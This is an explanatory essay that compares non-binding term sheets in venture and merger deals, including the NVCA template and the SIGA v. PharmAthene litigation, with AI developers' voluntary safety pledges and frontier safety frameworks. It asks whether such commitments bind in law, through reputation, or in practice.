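# Non-binding term sheets as a model for voluntary AI safety commitments, and whether such commitments bind in practice

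## How term sheets and AI safety pledges work

A term sheet is a short document that states the main terms of a planned deal before the parties write the full contract. Venture-capital investors sign term sheets with start-ups, and buyers of private companies sign them with sellers, sometimes calling them "letters of intent" or "memoranda of understanding". Most of a term sheet usually has no legal force. The same is true of a voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, which is a public promise that an AI developer makes without being required to by contract or statute. A developer might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

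Contract scholars have studied why businesses write down promises that courts will mostly ignore, and whether those promises have any effect. Commentators have likened political frameworks on AI to term sheets, but no established school of thought applies the model of venture-deal term sheets to AI developers' pledges, so the analogy needs testing case by case.

### The stages of a deal

A deal to fund or buy a private company usually starts with talks. If both sides want to go on, they sign a term sheet. The investor or buyer then has lawyers and accountants investigate the company's finances, contracts and legal position, a step called due diligence. The lawyers also draft the definitive agreement, the full, legally binding contract that the term sheet is meant to lead to. At the closing, money and shares change hands. In acquisitions, the closing can come weeks or months after the parties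 sign the definitive agreement, while they wait for a regulator's approval or arrange financing.

Parties negotiate a complex transaction in stages because nobody can settle every term in one meeting and different experts handle different issues, as Choi and Triantis point out in *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*. A term sheet records what the two sides have agreed so far and sets ground rules for the remaining negotiations.

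The stages overlap more than the list suggests. Hwang (2018), in *Deal Momentum*, interviewed twelve mergers and acquisitions lawyers and concluded that parties usually sign the preliminary agreement after most of the initial investigation, when both are already fairly serious. Later checks can still end the deal. Landy (2026), in *Deal Killers*, cites a belief among practitioners that up to 40% of mergers and acquisitions fail during due diligence. That figure is an estimate, not a count, and it seems at odds with Hwang's finding that parties who sign almost always go on to a formal contract. According to Landy, these deals usually fail because the buyer learns something that worsens its view of the company's long-term value, and rarely because of a dispute over price.

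Once the parties sign the definitive agreement, it normally replaces the term sheet. Lawyers include an "integration clause", under which the new contract supersedes earlier agreements on the same subject. But according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *When Term Sheet Provisions Survive the Execution of Definitive Agreements* (2025), a party can rebut the presumption that the contract replaces the term sheet by presenting evidence that both sides meant the term sheet to stay in force alongside it.

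### Commercial terms and rules for the negotiation

Wittmann (2026), in *It's Non-Binding*, advises clients to treat a term sheet as two documents in one. The first is a non-binding outline of the deal, covering the price, structure and closing conditions. The second is a short list of enforceable promises about how the parties will behave while the deal is pending.

The standard American template is the *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body. Under the first paragraph of the 2020 version, the exclusivity and confidentiality provisions bind the company whether or not the financing goes ahead. The other terms, including valuation, dividends and board seats, create no legal obligation until everyone has signed the definitive agreements. The investor makes no commitment to invest, so the binding provisions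 mostly constrain the start-up.

*Exclusivity*, or a "no-shop", is a promise not to seek or negotiate a rival deal for a set number of days. For example, a founder who accepts a 30-day no-shop on 1 March may not discuss an investment with another fund until the end of the month. According to Febles (2023), in *Are Term Sheets Really Nonbinding?*, 30 days is typical in venture deals, and the promise is meant to make the investor comfortable spending time and legal fees on the company. Wittmann gives 60 or 90 days as examples for acquisitions.

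*Confidentiality* is a promise to keep the terms of the deal, or the information the parties exchange, from outsiders. For example, a founder bound by it cannot show one investor's price to another to seek a better offer. This promise can last much longer than the others. Wittmann describes confidentiality obligations that run for two or three years after the term sheet ends, and sellers who wrongly assume that all their obligations ended with the no-shop.

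The *duty to negotiate in good faith* requires parties to try honestly to reach a final agreement in line with the terms already settled, but doesn't guarantee that they will reach one. An investor who has agreed to value a start-up at $20 million would probably breach this duty by insisting on $10 million the day before signing, with no new facts to justify the change. Choi and Triantis treat keeping to the settled terms as the centre of the duty. The terms are "sticky rather than fixed" because a judge considers how far a party strayed from them and with what excuse.

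American law imposes no general duty to negotiate in good faith. Parties have to agree to one, and whether courts will enforce that agreement depends on the state. Febles notes that courts in Texas and Virginia will not enforce an express promise to negotiate in good faith, while Delaware's will. The NVCA template is a little unclear about whether its good-faith sentence is binding. The sentence opens a clause that the template's first paragraph makes binding, and according to a footnote, a "nonbinding" term sheet may create an enforceable duty to negotiate under some states' laws.

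The term *stand-still* has several meanings. In takeovers it usually stops a bidder from buying shares. *Standstills in public M&A deals* (Colla and Tan, 2024) describes the practice in Australia, where a company lets a possible buyer see non-public information and the buyer promises not to acquire its shares without consent for a fixed period, usually six to twelve months. This protects the board from a hostile bid by someone who has seen that information, much of which is out of date by the time the period ends. Clifford Chance (2024) gives a range of three to twelve months. Divestopedia's *Standstill Agreement* lists other meanings, including a promise not to deal with third parties during talks (in effect a no-shop) and an arrangement that spares a borrower from foreclosure.

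In AI pledges, a stand-still clause is best understood as a promise not to change one's position in specified ways for a set period while talks or checks go on. This meaning is broader than the one used in takeovers, and the period is shorter. For example, a developer might agree to hold back a finished model for thirty days while an outside laboratory tests it.

### What developers promise, and to whom

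Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made safety pledges to different audiences. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) describes eight commitments that the White House secured in 2023 from a group of companies that grew to 15. These cover three broad duties: to make products safe before release, to secure models and systems, and to earn public trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and pledges that an industry alliance coordinated among 17 Chinese companies later that year. Other promises appear only in a company's own published policy and are addressed only to the public.

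An investor signs the same term sheet as the founder, spends money relying on it, and will notice within days if the founder turns to another investor. With an AI safety pledge, the public signs nothing and often cannot see what the developer does.

The most detailed pledges are in *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches a stated danger threshold. The core of a safety framework is a set of "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

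METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
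|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would pose a severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for ceasing to build the model | 8 |
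| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the developer will revise the policy | 12 |

Every developer on the list included a way to change its framework, and a third of them set no condition for halting development. An update clause is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew what models would be able to do in 2026, but it also lets a company rewrite its own promise.

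The wording is often loose as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same twelve frameworks and found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company has broken such a promise. The paper also scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did.

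### Four senses of "bind"

Arguments about whether a pledge "binds" tend to go wrong because the word can mean four things: a court can enforce the pledge; a regulator can enforce it; the company might lose reputation, staff or business if it breaks the pledge; or the pledge changes what the company does.

Lawyers usually use "binding" to mean enforceable in court. Garton and Garrett (2026) report a recent example from Delaware in *Current Month (May 2026)*. Look Dynamics signed a term sheet with Postbit that included a duty to negotiate a merger in good faith, took $360,605.12 from Postbit, and then announced that it would look elsewhere. Look Dynamics lost by default after failing to replace its lawyers, and the court awarded Postbit the whole sum as reliance damages, which compensate for money spent because of a promise. The court refused expectation damages, which would have covered the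 profit from the promised deal, because Postbit had no meaningful evidence of what that profit would have been. A member of the public disappointed by an AI safety framework would ordinarily have no contract to sue on.

A regulator can act where no private party has a claim, if a legislature has given it the power. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues write that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

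Choi and Triantis observe that moral, relational or reputational sanctions may support agreements that have no legal consequence. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals have an incentive to follow. A company may then lose more by keeping its promise than by breaking it.

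A promise can be legally binding and still do very little to change the promisor's behaviour, as a Delaware judgment of September 2026 illustrates. iDentivisuals, a start-up with software for detecting emotions, was negotiating a term sheet to license its technology. The first draft was "for discussion purposes only", but the start-up pressed to make the term sheet binding so that it could show investors a signed licence, and the prospective licensee agreed. Zurn (2026), in *Candor Compass LLC v. Identivisuals SRL*, held that the document was a fully binding contract and that the licensee was entitled to an order enforcing it. Yet the start-up had never delivered the technology. It had stopped paying its developers before it signed, and concealed this.

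Developers also sometimes appear to keep their pledges. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that pledges can bind without legal enforcement, but outside checks on compliance were still scarce, and the companies might have added the safeguards anyway.

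The comparison with term sheets may not explain why developers keep some of their pledges. Hwang argues that people sign term sheets when they already expect to go through with the deal, so signing reflects their willingness more than it creates it. If the same holds for AI, a kept pledge may show only that a company promised what it already meant to do. The informative cases would then be pledges that became harder to keep after the company made them.

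Investors and founders who sign a term sheet are negotiating towards a definitive agreement that both want. A judge can look to that planned contract to decide what good faith was meant to achieve, and the wait for it is short enough for a founder to turn other investors away in the meantime. Developers who sign a safety pledge have usually not agreed to negotiate anything further. A legislature may later pass a law on the same subject, but it has not promised to, and until it does, there is no date by which the pledge must either become binding or lapse.

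## An ordinary venture term sheet and why it is usually kept

Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes the NVCA's model documents, which include the term sheet and the longer contracts, as the industry benchmark for American venture deals. NVCA (2022) released an enhanced edition of the term sheet with market data on 33 terms, so founders and investors can see how common each one is. Since then the NVCA has worked mainly on the contracts. NVCA (2025) announced changes to five documents, and NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* lists seven in the latest revision, but neither list includes the term sheet.

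The enforceable part of the 2020 edition consists of the opening paragraph and a single clause near the end, under "other matters".

### Whom each clause binds

In the opening paragraph of the NVCA template, the company accepts the no-shop and confidentiality provisions "in consideration of the time and expense" that the investors devote to the deal. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and here the investors give their time and legal fees. The investment itself depends on several conditions, including "satisfactory completion of financial and legal due diligence", which makes it easy for the investors to change their minds.

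The no-shop lasts for a number of days that the parties fill in, counted from the day the company accepts. During that time, the company and its founders may not "solicit, initiate, encourage or assist" any proposal, negotiation or offer from anyone else to buy the company's shares. Optional wording extends this to a sale of the whole company or any material part of its assets. The company and its founders must also promptly tell the investors about any third-party inquiry, including an unsolicited email from a competing fund.

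HSBC Innovation Banking gives a range of 30 to 45 days, slightly longer than Febles's. In a British survey that TechRound reported, 35% of investors expected four weeks.

The template requires the company, but not the investor, to keep the terms confidential, and it sets no end date. The company may show the terms to its employees, stockholders, directors, accountants and lawyers, and to other potential investors whom the lead investor accepts.

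Both sides promise to work "in good faith expeditiously towards the Closing", but the term sheet's opening paragraph makes this clause binding on "the Company" without mentioning the investor. The investor could therefore argue that its own promise is unenforceable, though that argument might fail in Delaware, whose courts enforced this kind of duty in *SIGA v. PharmAthene*. The founders are in a similar position, because the no-shop clause names them but the opening paragraph does not.

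| Promise in the 2020 template | Company | Founders | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to seek or assist a rival offer | Yes | Yes | No |
| To report outside inquiries | Yes | Yes | No |
| To keep the terms confidential | Yes | No | No |
| To work in good faith towards closing | Yes | No | Yes, but perhaps unenforceable |
| To complete the deal on the stated terms | No | No | No |

The lopsidedness makes more sense given that the investor pays its own legal fees if the deal fails, which is why it wants the no-shop. The company is supposed to cover those fees, up to an agreed cap, only if the financing closes.

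The NVCA template has no stand-still clause of the kind that bidders sign in takeovers, so such clauses are presumably rare in ordinary venture deals. They would serve little purpose there because a venture investor mostly buys new shares, which the company has to agree to issue, whereas a hostile bidder can buy a listed company's shares on the stock market.

Two other provisions in the template come closer to a stand-still. The first is optional and applies to foreign investors who invest before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks, has cleared the deal. Until then, the investor may not control the company, take a board seat or see its non-public technical information. The second is a "lock-up", under which investors agree not to sell their shares for up to 180 days after the company goes public, provided that all its directors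 and officers accept the same restriction. Both take legal effect only through the definitive agreements. They are better models for AI pledges than the takeover stand-still because the first restricts a party while a government checks for danger, and the second applies only if others accept the same limit.

A confidentiality agreement can also work as a stand-still by accident. Hwang mentions Martin Marietta, which signed a fairly standard confidentiality agreement with Vulcan without much negotiation. When Martin Marietta later made a hostile $5.5 billion bid for Vulcan, a Delaware court used the agreement to block the bid.

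### One financing from signature to closing

Suppose Larkfield, an invented maker of soil sensors, wants money from Harbour, an invented venture fund. On 1 June 2026 the company, its founders and Harbour sign a term sheet on the NVCA model. Harbour will invest $6 million at a "pre-money" valuation of $18 million, which is what the two sides think the company is worth before the investment. Larkfield would then be worth $24 million, and Harbour would own a quarter of it. The no-shop lasts 30 days, until 1 July, and the parties choose Delaware law.

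Harbour's lawyers start checking Larkfield's patents, customer contracts and share register. On 11 June, day 10, a rival fund called Kestrel sends the founders an unprompted email offering $6 million at a pre-money valuation of $24 million. The existing shareholders would keep 80% of the company instead of 75%, for the same money.

The founders may read the email, and they have to tell Harbour about it. They may not ask Kestrel for details, send it the accounts or reveal what Harbour is paying. The no-shop doesn't explicitly ban accepting a complete, unprompted offer, but the founders would find it hard to sell shares to Kestrel without "assisting" a negotiation, and a careful lawyer would tell them not to try.

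Larkfield could ask Harbour to raise its price or release it from the no-shop, and Harbour could refuse. Larkfield could also decline to sell shares to Harbour, because the sale is in the non-binding part of the sheet. But the no-shop would continue until 1 July, since it applies whether or not the financing goes ahead. Stalling for three weeks and then signing with Kestrel would be risky, because Larkfield has promised to work quickly and in good faith towards closing with Harbour, and a Delaware court might well enforce that promise.

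Suppose instead that on day 10 Harbour's partners meet another sensor company with a stronger product. They are free to negotiate with that company, offer it a term sheet and fund it. They can also drop Larkfield, because Larkfield's term sheet does not commit Harbour to invest. Harbour would lose whatever it had spent on lawyers, perhaps $30,000 by this point, and Larkfield might already have lost Kestrel. Larkfield could complain that Harbour had not worked in good faith towards closing. Harbour could reply that the opening paragraph bound only Larkfield, or that it was dissatisfied with something in its due diligence.

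In the ordinary case, neither side does any of this. The founders tell Harbour about Kestrel's email and do not pursue it. Late in June, Harbour's lawyers discover that a former contractor still owns part of Larkfield's software, so Larkfield gets the contractor to sign over the rights, and the price stays at $18 million. The no-shop ends on 1 July, before the definitive agreements are finished. From 2 July Larkfield may talk to Kestrel, but it must still keep Harbour's terms confidential. On 24 July, day 53, the parties sign the agreements, Harbour sends the $6 million, and Larkfield pays Harbour's lawyers up to the agreed cap.

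The three weeks between the end of the no-shop and the closing are probably realistic. About half the funds in the British survey expected to need eight to twelve weeks for due diligence and contracts, at least twice as long as a four-week no-shop. If that is typical, many founders are free to look for a better offer well before they receive the money, restrained only by the promise of good faith.

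### Why parties keep to terms that do not bind them

Hwang's explanation of why parties go ahead anyway is based on the twelve interviews, law firms' memos to clients, and a search for court opinions in New York and Delaware. Nine of the lawyers interviewed worked at law firms and three worked inside companies. The search found fewer than fifty opinions on preliminary agreements in large business deals between 2007 and 2017, while companies announced 9,802 deals in the United States in 2014 alone.

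The interviews also suggest that fear of a lawsuit explains little. Only two of the lawyers had heard of anyone threatening to sue over a preliminary agreement, and none had worked on a case that went to court. They thought bad faith would be very hard to prove, since a buyer can nearly always find a respectable reason to leave. Most also included provisions that let either side walk away at any time.

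Hwang nevertheless found that preliminary agreements were "sticky". The parties usually completed the deal, they kept close to the original price and other business terms, and a party that wanted to change something usually felt it had to give a reason. McCarter & English (2020) describes the same expectation in venture deals, where a departure from the term sheet needs a justification, such as an unwelcome discovery during due diligence. Since such discoveries rarely help the company, the firm advises founders to get the best terms they can before signing.

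Hwang attributes parties' adherence to term sheets to the momentum a deal has already built up. The research that executives and bankers do before signing determines the price. The lawyers' checks afterwards take much longer but mostly confirm what the buyer already believes. On this account, the term sheet only marks the moment when a deal has become likely, and the parties would have behaved well without it.

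Deals involving listed companies are one piece of evidence that a term sheet isn't essential. Parties to those deals tend to avoid preliminary agreements, because signing one might oblige them to tell the market about a deal that could still collapse, but the deals get done anyway.

Why bother with one, then? Hwang's interviewees described several uses that do not depend on a court:

- **Signalling.** Paying lawyers to negotiate a term sheet is a way to show that one is serious. One lawyer compared it to giving a gift while dating, which shows some commitment without being an engagement. Keeping to the terms afterwards also builds trust between people who may have to deal with each other daily for months.
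- **Organisation.** A written outline gives the board something to vote on and the lawyers something to draft from. It can also let the parties start an antitrust review or arrange a loan before the full contract exists.
- **Moral pressure.** Several lawyers spoke of a handshake or a gentleman's agreement. Business people did not want to go back on their word, even when they would probably never do another merger.

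Hwang adds that the advisers may care about their reputations when their clients do not. A few elite law firms work on most large deals, and a firm that will soon face the same firms again has reason to discourage a client from backing out.

The moral pressure counts slightly against the claim that term sheets do not cause good behaviour. One New York lawyer recalled clients who wanted a larger escrow, which is money that a neutral party holds back from the seller in case of later problems, but felt unable to ask for it because they had put a smaller figure in the term sheet. The document seems to have changed what they did. The evidence from listed companies doesn't settle the question, because it shows that deals can close without a term sheet but not that they would close on the same terms.

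A more modest version of Hwang's claim seems easier to defend, namely that signing a term sheet has little effect on whether a deal happens but may help keep the details from changing. If AI pledges work the same way, they would affect details such as how many days a developer gives outside testers more than whether the developer tests its models at all.

Hwang's twelve interviews are also a small sample, and the lawyers did not entirely agree. One from Silicon Valley had seen "plenty of deals where buyers walk" before the definitive agreement, which fits better with the high failure rate Landy reports. Hwang studied private mergers, and she notes that binding preliminary agreements are more common in venture capital. The same lawyer thought reputation might matter more there as well. So venture investors and founders may have stronger outside reasons to keep their promises than the parties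 in her study did.

### How often signed venture term sheets lead to a deal

The best numbers on venture deals come from *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. For every deal it closed, the average firm considered about 100 companies, met the managers of 28, began due diligence on 4.8 and offered a term sheet to 1.7. Venture investors therefore usually do a lot of checking before they make an offer, which suggests that Hwang's account of the timing holds outside mergers too.

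The figure of 1.7 means that about 60% of the term sheets offered led to a deal. The other 40% include offers that start-ups turned down, so this is not the failure rate of signed term sheets. If three funds each offer a start-up a term sheet and it signs with one, two offers come to nothing although nobody has broken a promise. Competition of this kind seems to be common. Firms that specialise in older companies, which are easier for outsiders to evaluate, offered 2.3 term sheets per deal, compared with 1.5 for firms that specialise in young ones. Gompers and colleagues attribute the difference to greater competition for the older companies.

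Some of the failures come after the start-up has accepted, for example because the lawyers can't agree on the contracts. The survey has no separate count of these. But since a start-up normally has to sign a term sheet before closing the deal, the success rate for signed sheets should be at least 60%, and is probably much higher.

People in the industry give a wide range of estimates:

| Source | Basis | Share of signed term sheets that close |
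|---|---|---|
| OpenView's *How to Avoid a Busted Venture Capital Deal* | A venture firm's forecast for its own deals | About two-thirds |
| GoingVC | A guess by Brock Blake, head of the loan marketplace Lendio | About 90% |
| SaaStr's *A VC Seems Interested. What Are the Odds a Deal Happens?* | A rule of thumb for sheets with every term agreed | 50% to 90% |

None of these is a count of actual deals. OpenView's forecast is perhaps the most informative, because a firm planning its own investments has a reason to get the number right, but the forecast covers only that firm. Lawyers' impressions are more favourable. According to National Law Review's *A Term Sheet is Not a Deal* (2017), a founder with a signed sheet from a reputable investor has a very good chance of completing the deal, usually on mostly the same terms.

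Better evidence on mergers may come from a survey by Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia. Inviting deal lawyers to take it in November 2025, Talley wrote in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Practitioners* that researchers know surprisingly little about how preliminary agreements shape negotiations. Among other things, he asks how often the parties revise the first terms during due diligence. The answers would test Hwang's finding that the terms rarely change much, but only for mergers, not for venture deals.

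### Reputation among investors

The law restrains the start-up much more than the investor, but reputation seems to restrain the investor more. A founder may raise money only a few times in a lifetime. According to Gompers and colleagues, a venture fund makes about four investments a year and finds most of them through its contacts. Other investors refer a fifth of the deals. A fund that founders and other investors distrust may therefore see fewer good companies.

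Investors trade information all day, according to the venture capitalist Mark Suster, who has talked with many of them about which funds pull out of deals. He advises founders not to attack a fund publicly for pulling out of a deal, but to warn other entrepreneurs privately once they have calmed down. A withdrawal also hurts the founder, because other investors may wonder what the first one found.

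Founders seem to face milder consequences for backing out. SaaStr's *Can an entrepreneur back out of a signed term sheet* says they can probably withdraw without much damage to their reputation, even just to take an offer they prefer. A founder who does this during the no-shop may still be in breach of contract. Most of the trouble comes from investors who back out. According to SaaStr, this is fairly rare among well-known, traditional funds but fairly common among other investors, who often do not regard a signed term sheet as a full commitment.

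Investors' own accounts fit this pattern. Threshold, a venture firm, could not recall ever withdrawing a term sheet that both sides had signed, though it knew of founders whose investors had left a few days before closing. An investor at Primary Venture Partners wrote *One Thing I Never Thought I’d Do…* (2016) after walking away from a term sheet. The article calls a term sheet "effectively a moral commitment" and warns that breaking one can seriously damage an investor's reputation. Both firms write partly to attract founders, so they have reason to exaggerate their reliability, but their choice to advertise it suggests that founders care about it.

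The investor also has to work with the founder afterwards, typically for more than five years, according to Primary Venture Partners. An investor who forces a desperate founder to accept a lower price in the last week may save money but then have to run the company with someone who resents it.

Reputation works less well when competition is strong. AVC's *The "Pulled" Term Sheet* explains that when many investors want the same company, some sign a term sheet early to lock up the deal and do their research afterwards. They then find that they want different terms or do not want to invest at all. Gompers and colleagues also describe "pre-emptive" term sheets, which funds occasionally offer before formal due diligence for the same reason. AVC advises founders to make investors finish their work before anyone signs, though this is hard when an investor offers an attractive price. Strictly Business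 Law Blog's *Guide to Negotiating a Venture Capital Round* (2017) recommends keeping several funds interested until the main terms are settled, because a founder who has committed to one has little leverage left.

Pre-emptive term sheets, which investors sign early, support Hwang's theory. They have much the same legal status as ordinary ones, but the investor has not yet done the work that makes a deal likely, and these are the sheets investors tend to abandon. This is worrying for AI safety, because many developers' pledges resemble pre-emptive term sheets more than ordinary ones, in that developers wrote them before they knew how dangerous their future models would be or what the safeguards would cost. They also wrote them while competing hard with one another.

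A sudden change in the market can also lead an investor to go back on a promise made carefully. During the coronavirus pandemic, some funds withdrew from signed term sheets or demanded very different terms, often when the start-up had nearly run out of cash. Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, called this brutal, and also foolish because founders would remember it. But one investor was concerned about his reputation with the people whose money he managed, rather than with founders. He said that if he honoured a deal from the week before, they would think him an idiot and refuse to invest with him again.

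## The SIGA v. PharmAthene case, in which a non-binding term sheet was enforced

In early 2006 SIGA Technologies, a small American drug company that was nearly out of money, agreed a term sheet with another company, PharmAthene, for a licence to SIGA's drug. After the drug did well in trials, SIGA abandoned those terms and demanded far more. PharmAthene sued in Delaware and nine years later won $113 million, even though each page of the term sheet carried the footer "Non Binding Terms".

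### The term sheet and the contracts around it

SIGA bought the rights to ST-246, an antiviral drug for smallpox, in 2004. By late 2005 it needed about $16 million more to finish developing the drug, according to the trial judge's opinion in *PharmAthene, Inc. v. SIGA Technologies, Inc.* (Parsons, 2011). SIGA had never brought a drug to market, and its largest shareholder would not invest again. PharmAthene was an obvious partner, but it had pulled out of a merger with SIGA two years earlier, so SIGA insisted on settling the terms of a licence before it would discuss another merger.

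The companies finished a two-page term sheet on 26 January 2006 but never signed it. Under its terms, PharmAthene would get an exclusive worldwide licence to the drug, and SIGA would get fees and royalties. When merger talks resumed, PharmAthene wanted a complete licence contract as a fallback. SIGA's chairman, Donald Drapkin, refused to pay lawyers to draft one and suggested attaching the term sheet to the merger documents instead. PharmAthene's lawyer recalled Drapkin saying that if the merger did not close, "you'll have the license."

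Two contracts then gave the term sheet its legal importance. On 20 March PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million under a bridge loan agreement. Section 2.3 obliged both companies, if the merger fell through, to negotiate a licence in good faith "in accordance with the terms set forth" in the attached term sheet. SIGA also promised not to negotiate with anyone else for 90 days. On 8 June the companies signed a merger agreement, and section 12.3 repeated both promises.

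So the duty to negotiate came from the loan and merger agreements, and the term sheet only supplied the terms. Parsons rejected PharmAthene's argument that the sheet was itself a binding licence. If PharmAthene had held only the unsigned two-page sheet, its case would have been much weaker. The sheet's status is easy to get wrong. In the final appeal, *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*, Seitz (2015) writes in a heading that the companies signed the sheet, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2013) at one point places the duty to negotiate in the sheet itself.

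### SIGA's new demands

The day after signing the merger agreement, SIGA's chief scientist learned that the drug, ST-246, had won a $5.4 million government grant. "It is a damn shame we had to merge," the finance chief wrote back. In September SIGA received a further $16.5 million government contract. The merger agreement let either company withdraw if the merger had not closed by 30 September. The securities regulator had not approved the paperwork by then, and SIGA's board ended the merger on 4 October. Two weeks later the company announced that ST-246 had given complete protection against smallpox in a trial on primates.

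Ending the merger triggered the duty to negotiate a licence. PharmAthene sent a draft based on the term sheet. SIGA replied on 21 November with a 102-page proposal for a jointly owned company, on very different terms.

| Term | January term sheet | SIGA's November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront and licence fees | $6 million, of which $2 million at once | $100 million |
| Payments for reaching milestones | $10 million | $235 million |
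| Royalties on sales | 8% to 12% | 18% to 28% |
| SIGA's further share of profit | Half of any margin above 20% on sales to the US government | Half of all remaining profit |
| PharmAthene's share of the total return, by its own expert's estimate | About 70% | 16% |

PharmAthene said it would consider splitting the profits equally. SIGA answered that the two sides had "nothing more to talk about" unless PharmAthene stopped treating the term sheet as binding. PharmAthene sued on 20 December 2006. SIGA's internal emails from those weeks put the value of the drug at between $3 billion and $5.6 billion.

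### The rulings from 2011 to 2015

After an eleven-day trial, Parsons found that SIGA had broken its promise to negotiate in good faith. He thought a lump sum for lost profits would be too speculative, so he awarded PharmAthene a share of any future profits from the drug.

SIGA appealed, arguing that the term sheet had been a mere "jumping off point". According to Sullivan & Cromwell's account of the 2013 judgment, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the companies had to negotiate towards a licence with "substantially similar" economic terms. SIGA warned that such a rule would make ordinary negotiations risky. The court replied that a party is liable only if it proposes terms substantially different from the earlier ones and does so in bad faith, which means knowingly doing wrong, not just showing poor judgement.

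The court also ruled, for the first time in Delaware, that the victim of such a breach can recover expectation damages, the profit it would have made from the deal. The victim has to show that the parties would have reached an agreement if the other side had negotiated in good faith, and prove its loss with reasonable certainty. The court sent the case back to Parsons to reconsider the award.

PharmAthene's expert put the lost profit at $1.07 billion. Parsons moved the expected start of sales from 2008 to 2010, roughly halved the sales to the American military, and removed foreign sales and repeat purchases. These changes reduced the estimate to $113 million.

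Seitz, writing for the majority in 2015, upheld the figure. PharmAthene had to prove that it would have made some profit, but the amount could be an estimate, and SIGA had to bear any doubt that its own breach had created. For example, PharmAthene's development costs were unknown because SIGA had never let it develop the drug, so that doubt counted against SIGA. Foreign sales were uncertain for reasons unconnected with the breach, so SIGA did not have to pay for them. SIGA put the total at about $195 million, including interest to January 2015. It had filed a plan of reorganisation eight days before the ruling.

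### Agreements to agree, Type I and Type II

American courts classify incomplete agreements by how committed the parties meant to be. An *agreement to agree* has no legal force, because the parties either did not intend a court to enforce it or settled too few terms for a court to enforce. In a *Type I preliminary agreement*, the parties have settled everything they think needs negotiating and want a formal document mainly as a formality. A court will enforce the agreement in full even if that document is never written. In a *Type II preliminary agreement*, the parties have settled some major terms and bound themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. If they do so and still fail to agree, either party may leave without paying damages.

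The two numbered types come from *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune*, which Judge Pierre Leval decided in New York in 1987. The Tribune newspaper company had accepted an insurer's commitment to lend it $76 million for 14 years at a fixed rate. Interest rates then fell, which made the loan expensive. Tribune refused to go ahead unless it could leave the loan off its balance sheet, a condition not in the commitment letter. Leval held that Tribune had promised to negotiate the open terms within the framework of the letter and had broken that promise.

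Tribune's accounting demand shows how courts use settled terms to judge good faith. A judge can compare a negotiator's proposal with the terms in the earlier document. Without those terms, the judge would have to distinguish greed from ordinary bargaining, which is hard. Choi and Triantis observe in *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements* that courts decline to enforce a duty of good faith when the parties have settled no terms or framework.

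SIGA had a reason to want more, since the drug was now worth more, but the term sheet already accounted for the drug's success through milestone payments and royalties that rose with sales. The duty to negotiate in good faith still left some room to bargain. Parsons thought honest negotiations might have ended with an equal profit split and about $40 million in upfront and milestone payments, instead of the term sheet's $16 million. SIGA's mistake was to ask for $335 million and treat the term sheet as irrelevant.

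### How much a party should pay for negotiating in bad faith

Scholars and judges disagree about whether the victim should recover its lost profit or only the money it spent because of the promise, known as reliance damages. The law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott examined more than a hundred cases for *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements* (2007) and favoured reliance damages. As Hwang summarises their account, parties sign preliminary agreements when they don't yet know whether a deal is worth doing. Each has to spend money to find out, and is more willing to do so if a court will make a dishonest partner pay it back.

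Choi and Triantis think this explains too little. Parties who only wanted to protect their expenses could agree to reimburse each other. They often also want to stop each other from seeking a stronger bargaining position, and to settle who bears the risk if circumstances change before the final contract. Reliance damages do little for either purpose. SIGA could have repaid PharmAthene's costs and kept a drug it valued in the billions, and the trial court found that such an award would have been no remedy at all. Choi and Triantis therefore defend expectation damages where the victim can prove what the final contract would have contained.

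New York and California courts are more cautious. Justice Karen Valihura, who dissented in part from Seitz's judgment, cites New York's highest court, which refused in 1992 to "give the injured party the benefit of the bargain that was not reached". She also cites a 2002 California case in which Baskin Robbins had agreed to sell an ice cream plant to a man named Copeland and buy seven million gallons of ice cream from him over three years. The parties had not settled the price, the flavours or who would pay for spoilage when Baskin Robbins stopped negotiating. The court held that only reliance damages are available for breaking an agreement to negotiate, because nobody can know what the final terms would have been. Copeland had claimed lost profits and had not established reliance damages, so he received nothing.

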